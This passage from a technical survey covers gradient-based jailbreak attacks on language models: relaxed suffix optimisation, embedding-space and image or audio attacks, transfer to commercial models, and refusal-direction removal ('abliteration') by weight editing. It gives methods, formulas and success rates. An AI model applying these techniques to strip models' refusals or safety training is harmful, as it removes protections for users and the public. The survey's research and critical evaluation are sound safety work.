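Requiring whole tokens can make even a harmless task much harder. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) looks for suffixes that move a model's activations towards a target associated with answering in German. With 20 input vectors that could take any value, two small models answered in German on 97% and 93% of 30 prompts. Searching over whole tokens for the same target worked less well, and the paper lists the discrete search as a limitation.

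### Rounding during the search

If we round after every update to fix this, small updates have no effect. At B in the toy example, the gradient is (1, −1). A step of size 0.1 moves the vector to (0.9, 0.1), rounding returns it to B, and the next step does the same.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, get around this with a method called PEZ, which keeps an unrounded copy of the prompt, *P*. At each step it finds the real embeddings nearest to *P*, written *P*′, and computes the gradient there, but applies the update to *P*:

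*P* ← *P* − γ∇L(*P*′)

Here γ is the step size. In the toy example, small steps now add up in the copy, which moves to (0.9, 0.1), then (0.8, 0.2), and so on until C is nearer than B. Wen and colleagues took the idea from methods for training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

Wen and colleagues designed PEZ mainly to find prompts for image generators, and rounding helped with that task. On one dataset, prompts of eight real tokens produced images with a similarity score of 0.70 to the target images, compared with 0.41 for eight unrounded vectors. The researchers had optimised both kinds of prompt on a separate model that shared the generator's text encoder. The vectors probably exploited details of that model that the generator didn't share, which would have been harder with real tokens.

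### Sampling instead of averaging

Guo and colleagues used a different remedy in their attack, GBDA. It stores a score θ_*j* for each token and adds fresh random noise *g*_*j* to every score before turning the scores into weights:

π_*j* = exp((θ_*j* + *g*_*j*)/*T*) / Σ_*v* exp((θ_*v* + *g*_*v*)/*T*)

This is the Gumbel-softmax, named after the distribution that supplies the noise. If the attacker picked the token with the highest noisy score, each token's chance of being picked would be exactly its softmax probability. The formula is a smooth version of that random choice, and a higher temperature *T* makes it smoother. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at a temperature of 2, and 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1. At low temperatures, nearly every sample is close to either B or C and has a loss near 0.5, so the equal mixture of the two loses its advantage.

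The optimiser lowers the average loss over many samples. The attacker then draws real texts from the learned probabilities until one works. Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on text classifiers, including BERT, whose accuracy at sorting news stories fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. They warned that some samples might fail even when the relaxed loss was low.

### Why the first versions failed on chatbots

The two relaxations GBDA and PEZ produced no exact target strings in the 2023 comparison with GCG. On Vicuna, Zou and colleagues measured a final loss of 2.9 for GBDA and 2.3 for PEZ, against 0.1 for GCG. On Llama 2, the losses were 5.0, 4.5 and 0.3. The target strings averaged 16 tokens, and every token had to match. A classifier with four topics is much easier to fool, since many different changes to a story will make it choose one of the three wrong topics.

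Part of the problem with GBDA is that a low temperature makes each sample nearly a whole token but doesn't make the underlying probabilities favour any particular token, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. If every position in a 20-token suffix is still split evenly between two tokens, there are about a million possible suffixes, and perhaps only a few of them work.

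Hu and colleagues blame the softmax itself. Ignoring the noise and setting the temperature to 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is

∂L/∂θ_*j* = π_*j* (∂L/∂π_*j* − Σ_*v* π_*v* ∂L/∂π_*v*)

Because of the leading factor π_*j*, a token whose weight has fallen close to zero gets almost no gradient, however useful it would now be. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues ran GBDA with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each derivative by its recent size, which should offset some of the shrinkage.

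PEZ has no softmax. Like GCG, it takes its gradient at real tokens, but it updates the prompt without testing any candidates first, which is probably why it did so much worse.

Poor settings may also have caused some of the failure. After tuning GBDA, Geisler and colleagues reached a 40% success rate on Vicuna within a minute per request. Zou and colleagues had reported 4% for single requests, though the two teams judged success differently.

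### Making the mixtures concentrate

Geisler and colleagues drop the softmax and adjust the weights directly. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats

*X* ← Π_entropy(Π_simplex(*X* − α∇L(*X*)))

where *X* holds the weights, α is the step size and each Π moves the result to a nearby point that satisfies a constraint.

The first projection restores valid weights. It subtracts the same amount from every weight at a position and sets any negative result to zero, with the amount set so that the remaining weights add up to 1. For example, if an update leaves weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05, subtracting 0.15 gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third token drops out, but a later update can bring it back.

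The second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight can be spread, as measured by the Gini index, 1 − Σπ_*j*². The index is 0 for a whole token and 0.5 for an equal mixture of two. The weights 0.75 and 0.25 have an index of 0.375. If the limit were 0.18, the projection would push them apart to 0.9 and 0.1. For mixtures of B and C in the toy example, the Gini index happens to equal the rounding gap. In a real model it is only a rough guide to the gap, because the loss isn't a squared distance.

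After each update, PGD also rounds the suffix, measures the rounded suffix's loss and keeps the best rounded suffix so far, so the attacker doesn't depend on the last mixture rounding well. In one run, the projections narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. On Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests within a minute each, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA, though these figures come from a phrase-matching judge.

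The entropy constraint is a prominent part of PGD, but adding it lowered the loss only slightly. The average loss was 0.092 with neither the constraint nor variable suffix length, 0.085 with variable length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were about 0.01, so the difference between the last two results could easily be chance. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's improvement over GBDA to working directly with the mixture weights.

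Hu and colleagues tie the constraint to the attack's progress. Their method, ADC, keeps only the *S* largest weights at each position, where

*S* = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

When 11 or more tokens are wrong, *S* exceeds a vocabulary of 32,000, so it places no limit on the mixtures. With three wrong tokens, each position can mix about 20 candidates. With one, the average falls to 2.7, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a whole token. The search can therefore use any mixture until it finds a good region, and only then has to settle on whole tokens. ADC reached a 26.5% success rate on a version of the chatbot Zephyr trained to resist GCG, where earlier token-level attacks had scored close to zero.

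A third approach multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, use

*x*_*j* ← *x*_*j* exp(−η ∂L/∂*x*_*j*) / *z*

where η is the step size and *z* makes the weights at that position add up to 1. No weight can become negative, so the method needs no separate projection to remove negative weights. It also avoids the problem Hu and colleagues found with the softmax. A token with a weight of 0.0001 can grow by the same factor in one step as a token with a weight of 0.1, because the derivative isn't multiplied by the weight before it enters the exponential.

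This formula does not favour whole tokens, though, and Biswas and colleagues found that the rounding error stayed large even with PGD's entropy projection. They added two terms to the loss. One is the negative log of the largest weight at each position, which falls to zero as the mixture becomes a whole token. The other rewards entropy, so it works against the first. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models Using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025), a longer paper by the same team, says the entropy term encourages smoother distributions. Together, the two terms still made the mixtures more concentrated.

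Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic update converges on models with sufficiently smooth loss functions if the steps are small enough. The proof doesn't cover the version they tested, which uses Adam. It also applies only to the relaxed loss, so it doesn't guarantee that the rounded suffix will work.

Exponentiated gradient descent succeeded on 20.5% of 200 requests against Llama 2, compared with 13.5% for GCG and 8.5% for PGD. An attack counted as successful only if two judges agreed that it was. Against Mistral 7B, the rates were 60%, 49.5% and 46%. The PGD figures come from the team's reimplementation, because the original code wasn't public. An attack that optimises free vectors and rounds to the nearest tokens only at the end came last on all five models.

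### Are relaxations better than GCG?

*Claudini* compares these methods on its random-target task, using the same amount of computation for each. The figures are average losses on new targets, and the last column covers five models.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
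| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 7.08 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 3.66 | 11.21 |

The early relaxations performed much worse than GCG, while PGD and ADC matched it on average. ADC's results varied widely between models. It had the lowest loss of any method on Gemma 2 2B but did worse than GCG on Qwen and Llama 2.

ADC depends heavily on its settings. Tuning it on Qwen lowered its loss there from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its loss on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89. The best agent-designed method for this task was built on ADC, and the agent's failed experiments suggest that the way the mixtures shrink matters a lot. One early variant reached a training loss of 0.54 after tuning. Replacing ADC's rule with one based on the entropy at each position gave a loss of 12.1, and a version with a falling temperature reached 11.9. The agent tried these two alternatives only once each, so better settings might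 have lowered their losses.

Relaxation also isn't the best starting point for every target. When *Claudini*'s agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, their two best methods were discrete searches related to GCG. They succeeded on 75% and 80% of new requests, compared with 48% for the best published attack.

### Soft-GCG and Gemma 3

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, returned to the Gumbel-softmax. Their attack, Soft-GCG, uses the same formula as GBDA but lowers the temperature during the run, then takes the highest-scoring token at each position:

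*s*_*i* = argmax_*v* θ_*i*,*v*

Early on, the search can blend many tokens. Later, the samples are close to whole tokens, so the optimiser has to find scores that work without blending. Some runs also used a different token-forcing loss, which is zero only when each target token's logit exceeds every other token's logit by a set margin. A suffix that achieves some margin is more likely to still work after rounding.

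On Llama 2 7B, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, and had a higher measured success rate. When Cakar and colleagues split a fixed number of steps between the two methods, they got better results by giving Soft-GCG a larger share. The speed difference is large enough to be convincing, but the difference in success is less certain because they produced only one suffix per configuration in the long runs and judged success by phrase matching.

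That judge was very lenient on this model. In a separate experiment in the same paper, a GCG suffix scored 76% by phrase matching but 0% with each of two trained classifiers. Harmful requests with no suffix scored 39% by phrase matching and 0% with both classifiers.

Cakar and colleagues then ran Soft-GCG on Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Gemma 3 model | Measured success |
|---|---|
| 270M | 100% |
| 1B | 57.7% (±3.1) |
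| 4B | 33.6% (±10.4) |
| 12B | 0% |

They suggest that larger models may spread their safety constraints over more of their internal representation. The results are consistent with this but are weak evidence for it. The 270M model became incoherent under attack, and its gibberish counted as success because it contained no refusal phrases, so its 100% success rate doesn't show that it complied. Some of the successes at 1B and 4B could also be incoherent output.

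Limited compute could explain the zero success rate on the 12B model. The Gemma runs had a quarter as many steps as the long runs on Llama 2, and a larger model may need more. The success rate also doesn't show whether the optimiser failed to find a good mixture for the 12B model or found one that stopped working when rounded back to tokens.

Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens makes the search even harder, since a 20-token suffix has 5.2 million weights, compared with 640,000 for Llama 2. This complicates any comparison between Gemma and Llama, but it doesn't by itself explain the decline within the Gemma family, because all the Gemma 3 models have the same vocabulary.

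Attacks based on relaxation don't always get weaker as models grow, provided the computing budget grows too. In *Claudini*'s prompt-injection test, the ADC-based methods that succeeded on every case against the 70B version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded on at most 92% of cases against the 8B version. The attacks on the larger model had ten times the computing budget, enough for roughly as many steps as on the smaller one. The test didn't involve refusals.

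## Attacking the embeddings directly

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can skip the rounding step that ends every relaxation and feed the optimised vectors directly into the model. This embedding-space attack has no rounding gap, but it doesn't work on a service that accepts only text.

The search space is also larger. A mixture of three tokens with embeddings at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) lies inside the triangle they form, but a free vector can be anywhere, such as (3, −2).

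### The signed-gradient update

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, leave the request unchanged and append a few free vectors, *e*. At each step they differentiate the token-forcing loss with respect to every number in those vectors and apply

*e* ← *e* − α · sign(∇L(*x* ‖ *e*))

*x* stands for the embeddings of the request, ‖ joins the two sequences, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, so every number changes by α. If two derivatives are 0.002 and −3 and α is 0.1, the numbers change by −0.1 and +0.1. Ordinary gradient descent would change them by −0.0002 and +0.3. Among steps that change no number by more than α, the signed step gives the largest drop in loss predicted from the gradient. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent and two variants of it, and found the signed version the most stable.

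All the appended vectors move at once, with no limit on how far they can go and no candidate swaps to test.

The attacker can optimise for one request or for many. An individual attack minimises the loss for a single request *x*_*i* with its own target opening *y*_*i*. A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that minimises the average,

(1/*N*) Σ_*i* −log *p*(*y*_*i* | *x*_*i* ‖ *e*)

over *N* requests, much as GCG does for a universal suffix.

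### The refusal experiments

Schwinn and colleagues ran individual attacks on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using requests from HarmBench. Two were versions of Mistral and Llama 3 trained with circuit breaking, a defence that acts on the model's internal states and had stopped nearly every attack its developers tried. The attacks succeeded on 100% of requests for all five models and for the much larger Llama 3 70B. They took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 1,332 to 1,405 seconds for GCG.

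The difference in speed is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest. The attack could take ten times as many steps on the circuit-breaking models as on the others, yet its average times were hardly longer, so the times presumably run only until the attack first worked. GCG's times barely vary between models, so they seem to cover full runs.

Universal attacks, which use one set of vectors for every request, did almost as well. Schwinn and colleagues optimised the vectors on half of the requests and tested them on the other half. The attacks succeeded on 91.6% of the unseen requests to Llama 2, 97.5% of those to the circuit-breaking version of Mistral and 96.25% of those to the circuit-breaking version of Llama 3.

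The scoring rule raises the success rates of individual attacks. Schwinn and colleagues generated a reply at 20 evenly spaced points during each optimisation and counted the request as a success if the HarmBench classifier marked any of the 20 as harmful. Replies from successive stages of one run resemble each other, so they raise the rate less than 20 independent tries would, but the effect can still be large. In the first version of the paper, which used refusal phrases to judge replies, individual attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 68.5% of the time when only the first reply with the target opening counted, and 100% of the time when any reply did. Schwinn and colleagues defend the rule mainly for tests on models trained to forget something, where a single correct answer is enough to show that the information is still there.

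Universal attacks from the last optimisation step also did worse than those from earlier steps. The vectors had probably begun to overfit to the target openings, making the rest of the reply worse.

The success rates are also harder to interpret because Schwinn and colleagues inserted the target opening at the start of each reply they scored and let the model continue from there. Anyone with the weights can do this, so the attack is realistic, but some models might have continued harmfully from the opening alone. The paper gives no success rate for the opening without the vectors.

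### Compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative for someone who has the weights. Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful conversations, and after 50 iterations it complied with 88.8% of the test requests. The universal embedding attack reached the same rate after 9 iterations and 91.6% after 20, and needed less memory. The comparison somewhat favours the attack because it was trained on the other half of the benchmark used for testing, while the fine-tuning data came from a different collection. Even so, the attack matched fine-tuning by adding only a few vectors to the input, without changing the model's weights.

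Embedding attacks give the model input that matches no token, yet they lowered the perplexity of the replies for every model that Schwinn and colleagues measured, most of all for Mistral. Low perplexity can indicate fluent text, but it can also come from repetition, and some early attacks on the circuit-breaking models did make them repeat one character. The published examples are coherent, though sometimes off topic (a request about murder produced a guide to fraud), and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Under attack, replies from Llama 2 and Mistral also scored significantly higher on a toxicity classifier, though Vicuna's did not.

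### A stricter test

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, reran the attack on four small models. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged one final reply per request, and a reply counted as a success only if both called it harmful. The appended vectors succeeded on 17% to 49% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark.

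The table gives results for the 520 requests in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues introduced with GCG. The last column is for a new attack that changes the embeddings of the request instead of adding vectors after it.

| Model | GCG, two judges | Appended vectors, phrase matching | Appended vectors, two judges | Request's own vectors, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 29.0% | 69.8% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
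| Llama 2 7B | 37.5% | 40.6% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.5% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5% | 82.7% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

On Llama 3.2, most of the apparent successes contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. The drop from 100% has several possible causes: this test allowed one reply instead of 20, used stricter judges and apparently left the model to write its own opening. Appended vectors are much faster than GCG and still beat it on three of the four models, but the 100% success rate depends on how Schwinn and colleagues counted successes.

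Changing the request's own embeddings could destroy the request, so Li, Fung and colleagues penalized moving each vector away from its starting point. When they rounded the final vectors to the nearest tokens, they recovered the original prompt word for word every time. Changes to the embeddings can therefore alter whether a model refuses even when each vector stays closest to its own token.

Most replies stayed on topic. One exception was Llama 2's reply to a request for instructions to build a bomb, which listed flour, water, salt and baking soda. The success rate was between 37.5% and 50.0% on HarmBench, where the requests are harder.

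Some of the new attack's lead comes from extra attempts. It retried each failed request up to three times with a different target, while the attack using appended vectors had one run. After its first attempt, the new attack trailed the appended vectors on three of the four models by phrase matching, the only measure available at that stage. Li, Fung and colleagues also stress that a defence that looks for strange text would miss their attack, but this matters little in practice because someone who can write to a model's embeddings can usually switch off its filters too.

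### From vectors back to text

An attack that leaves the visible prompt unchanged stops working once its vectors are rounded to the nearest tokens. Appended vectors can be moved further, but Schwinn and colleagues didn't get effective text attacks by rounding those either.

They then used embedding vectors to make Llama 2 write text jailbreaks. They optimised a universal set of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and, with those vectors in place, asked the model for jailbreaks for the other half. It wrote 200 for each request, and this attack succeeded 43.6% of the time. Without the vectors, Llama 2 generally declined to write jailbreaks, and the success rate was 0%. The 43.6% is probably the share of requests for which at least one of the 200 prompts worked, in which case a typical prompt succeeded far less often.

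The vectors stopped Llama 2 from refusing, and the model then wrote these prompts as any capable writer of jailbreaks could, so the prompts aren't translations of the vectors. The experiment shows that an embedding-space attack can help someone attack text-only services, but it isn't evidence that any text would put the model in the same internal state as the vectors did.

### Images as continuous input

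Many commercial models accept pictures, which gives ordinary users an input that is almost continuous. In a typical open vision-language model, an image encoder processes the picture, and a smaller component, called the projector or adapter, converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same size as token embeddings. The language model then processes these vectors alongside the text. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values. Every step from these numbers to the vectors is differentiable, though the encoder and projector prevent an attacker from choosing the vectors freely.

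Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used this path a month before GCG appeared. They started from random images and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the model's reply began with a chosen toxic phrase. The attack worked every time on all the open models they tested, including one trained with human feedback. The changes were small, and those needed for LLaVA were only about a third to a fifth as large as those for the other models. The goal was easy by later standards, since a reply counted if it contained the chosen words. When the attack did produce actual advice, it was poor, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the models' limited ability.

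The text attacks of the time mostly failed on the same kind of model. Carlini and colleagues tried two, and the better one succeeded on at most 8% of attempts against Vicuna. This could have meant that Vicuna was robust to adversarial text, so they tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They used brute force to find short prompts that made the small model GPT-2 produce a very unlikely token, then ran each attack to see whether it could find any prompt that did the same. The better attack solved 11.1% of these problems, and 30.6% when allowed ten times as many tokens.

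Carlini and colleagues concluded that the text attacks were too weak to measure robustness. They conjectured that a better optimiser would find text that worked, because attacks with images had already shown that some input vectors produce harmful replies. GCG soon found such text, but this didn't show that the text worked in the same way as the images.

### Whether adversarial images transfer

Users of a closed model can upload any image, but they have to optimise it on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

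At first, image jailbreaks rarely transferred between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models, looking for single images that would work on many requests. An optimised image always jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within a few hundred steps, whether or not that model had had safety training. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but didn't transfer to a ninth.

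The exceptions were models that shared the same starting weights and differed only in some extra training data. An image made for one of these models raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. An image made for eight such models together transferred strongly to most of the targets. But an image made for an early version of a model lost most of its effect after the model was trained for two more passes through the same data.

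Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks on the data that all models share from attacks on a model's private representation of the data. For example, two networks can give the same output for every input even though the first stores its result in the first of two internal numbers and ignores the second, while the other does the reverse. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding (1, 0) to the internal numbers raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the other's unchanged.

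Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. One network computes *f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its internal vector and *w* is the weights applied to it. A second network has the rotated internal vector *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and correspondingly rotated weights, so both networks give the same output. Adding δ to the internal vector changes the first network's output by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ. If *Q* is a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the best attack on the first network is as likely to have the opposite effect on the second as the intended one, and the average size of the effect is about √(2/(π*H*)) of the original, or 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions.

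Real models differ by more than a rotation, but the embedding experiments agree with the theory. Free vectors optimised on one language model mostly had no effect on independently trained models with embeddings of the same size. They transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned on different data. The average cosine similarity between internal vectors (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was above 0.9 among the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independent models. The attacks varied a lot between random starts, which weakens the comparison.

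The theory fits images less well, because pixels are shared data just as text is, and adversarial images do transfer between ordinary image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues argue that the projector gives each vision-language model its own image encoding, so changing the pixels acts like changing a private representation. As evidence, they optimised the projector's output vectors using only the language model behind it, and these vectors did transfer. They tested only models with separate projectors, so the explanation may not hold for models that process images and text together from the start.

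### Image attacks in 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues said explicitly that they weren't ruling out transfer, and several groups have since achieved some. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) optimised images on the open model Qwen-VL and sent them to three commercial models. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues did the same in September and October 2026 with the newer Qwen3-VL and newer targets.

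| Source | Target | Success rate | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing No Evil* | GPT-4o | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 41.9% | 17.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.1% | 19.7% |

The comparison method in the first three rows is an earlier kind of adversarial image. In the last two, it is an image containing the harmful request as written text, which can be made without gradients. The results behind each average vary widely. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, the rate was 11.4% on one set of requests and 58.7% on another.

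The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, because the attack had more information about its target. For each target, Zhang and colleagues trained two small classifiers on its replies to earlier attack images, which requires querying the target many times before the attack starts. One classifier predicted whether the target would answer, and the other whether its answer would be harmful. The optimiser used these predictions alongside the gradient from the open model. The benchmark also includes requests for financial advice and legal opinions, which had some of the higher rates on GPT-5.6 (59.8% and 56.1%), so the average is a poor guide to the rate for dangerous requests.

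Avoiding overfitting to one target also seems to help. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that images optimised on a separate encoder transferred to commercial models, including Gemini. In tests on the open model MiniGPT-4, simply matching the encoder's features for a target gave a success rate of 18.2%, compared with 60.0% for the full method. The largest single gain came from matching several paraphrases of the target instead of one.

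When attackers have full access to the model, images remain as effective as they were in 2023. Zhang and colleagues report average success rates of 84.0% on Qwen3-VL 8B, 85.8% on InternVL3.5 8B and 98.0% on Gemma 3 12B. They also found that successful images can be connected through other successful images. Along a curve they optimised between two images that both broke Qwen3-VL, the loss stayed below about 0.0001, and all 21 images they sampled worked. Halfway along a straight line between the same two images, the loss rose to 5.26 and the attack failed.

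### Audio

Carlini and colleagues had predicted that attacks could also use sound, and the white-box version works in much the same way. The attacker adds a small disturbance δ to a recording *x* and adjusts δ by gradient descent until the model's reply to *x* + δ begins with the target opening. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) uses this setup, with the accompanying text fixed.

Audio isn't always continuous by the time it reaches the language model, though. *GRM* (2026), another study of gradient attacks on audio models, notes that some of these models first convert speech into discrete tokens. A small disturbance then has no effect unless it changes a token, the same problem that rounding causes in text.

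For closed audio models, the wording and the voice may matter more than optimised noise. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) varied the phrasing and spoken delivery of harmful requests, and describes this as more transferable than changing the sound wave directly. On one benchmark, an existing audio attack already had an 87.0% success rate against GPT-4o Realtime, whose gradients outsiders could not compute. Adding the new method raised the rate to 96.3%.

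## Changing activations and the refusal direction

An attacker who has the weights can also change the model's activations partway through the network without changing the input. This technique, activation steering, replaces an activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a fixed vector and α sets its strength, and the remaining layers use the new value. An embedding-space attack has to find input vectors that lead to compliance after passing through every layer. Steering can directly change what the early layers have already computed, such as a signal that the request is harmful.

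The attacker still needs a useful *v*. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one by subtracting one average from another.

### A direction from two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, where the model is about to start answering. For each layer and position, they computed

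*r* = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 3) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then *r* is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the vector of length 1 in the same direction, written *r̂*, is (0.6, 0.8). We measure how far an activation extends along *r̂* by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. This gives 4.8 for the harmful average and −0.2 for the harmless one.

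Averaging should cancel out the details of individual requests, but *r* also includes anything besides refusal that separates the two sets. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues later found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction itself and a separate one for refusal at the tokens after it.

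The averages at each layer and position give a candidate for *r*. Arditi and colleagues chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals on a separate set of harmful instructions. They also required that adding it make the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it leave the model's predictions on those requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction close to the output might stop refusals merely by blocking words like "I" that often begin them.

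### Removing and adding the direction

To remove the direction, Arditi and colleagues subtract each activation's component along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

In the example, the harmful average becomes (4, 3) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.12, −0.84). The harmless average becomes (1, −1) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is the same point because the two averages differed only along *r*. Removing that component leaves everything at right angles to *r* unchanged.

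They do this at every layer and position so that later layers can't add the direction back. To cause refusals, they add *r* at a single layer.

Both interventions worked on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

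An attacker can also make the removal permanent by editing the model's weights. For each weight matrix *W* that adds its output to the activations, the attacker replaces *W* with *W* − *r̂r̂*ᵀ*W*, which removes the output's component along *r̂*. This has exactly the same effect as editing the activations. The weight edit cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model and required no examples of harmful answers. Users of open models call the technique "abliteration".

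On 159 HarmBench requests, the results depended heavily on the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's message:

| Model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
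| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | not tested |

Llama 2's default system prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's has no safety instructions. But the two smaller Qwen models still scored 75.5% and 78.0% with Llama 2's prompt, so the wording alone doesn't explain the difference. An attacker with the weights can leave out the system prompt, so it barely limits the attack. Llama 2's result does limit the claim that a single direction controls refusal, because the model could evidently still avoid harmful answers without that direction when instructed to.

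Removing the refusal direction lowered scores on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average, but Qwen 7B's score on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell for every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

These benchmarks mostly measure ability, so they can miss changes in how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested two model families on decisions that the unedited models never refused to make. In both families, the edit changed how optimistic the decisions were and made the models use fewer words that express uncertainty. It also raised expressed confidence in one family and lowered it in the other. The refusal direction evidently carries, or overlaps with, information unrelated to refusal.

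### Directions found by gradient descent

An attacker can also treat the change to the activations as an unknown and optimise it. They add a vector δ at some layer, compute the token-forcing loss with the changed activations, and repeat

δ ← δ − η∇L(*h* + δ)

where η is the step size. This is an embedding-space attack moved further into the network.

The difference in means assumes that refusal appears as roughly the same shift on every harmful request, and that the two sets of requests differ in little else. A δ optimised for one request assumes only that some state at that layer leads to the chosen opening, so it can succeed where a shared direction fails. However, we learn less about the model from that success, which shows that such a state exists but not that the model ever uses that direction when it refuses. Neither method guarantees that any prompt would produce the altered activations.

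Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, use gradient descent to find one direction for all requests. Their loss has three parts:

L = λ₁L_remove + λ₂L_add + λ₃L_retain

L_remove is low when the model answers harmful requests with the direction removed, and L_add is low when it refuses harmless requests with the direction added. L_retain penalises any change in the model's replies to harmless requests when the direction is removed. The λs set the relative weights of these three losses.

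The optimised direction was barely better than the difference in means at stopping refusals. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed each direction from seven models, the success rates were within 2.5 points of each other on every model. Removing the optimised direction had smaller side effects, reducing accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 40% less on average. The comparison isn't fully independent, because they used the difference-in-means direction to generate the target replies for the optimiser. Still, the difference in means seems to achieve most of what a single direction can at that layer.

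### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to switch off most refusals in these models. That leaves room for others that would do the same. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for whole sets of them, in the form of cones:

{λ₁*b*₁ + … + λ_*N* *b*_*N*, with every λ_*i* ≥ 0}

The vectors *b*₁ to *b*_*N* are at right angles to each other, and every direction in the cone should control refusal. The λs here can't be negative, because reversing a vector could cancel its effect. The researchers found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose.

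Perpendicular directions can be different ways of acting on the same mechanism, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms. Removing one direction changes what later layers compute, and this can weaken another direction perpendicular to it. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect between the difference in means and a direction they had forced to be perpendicular to it.

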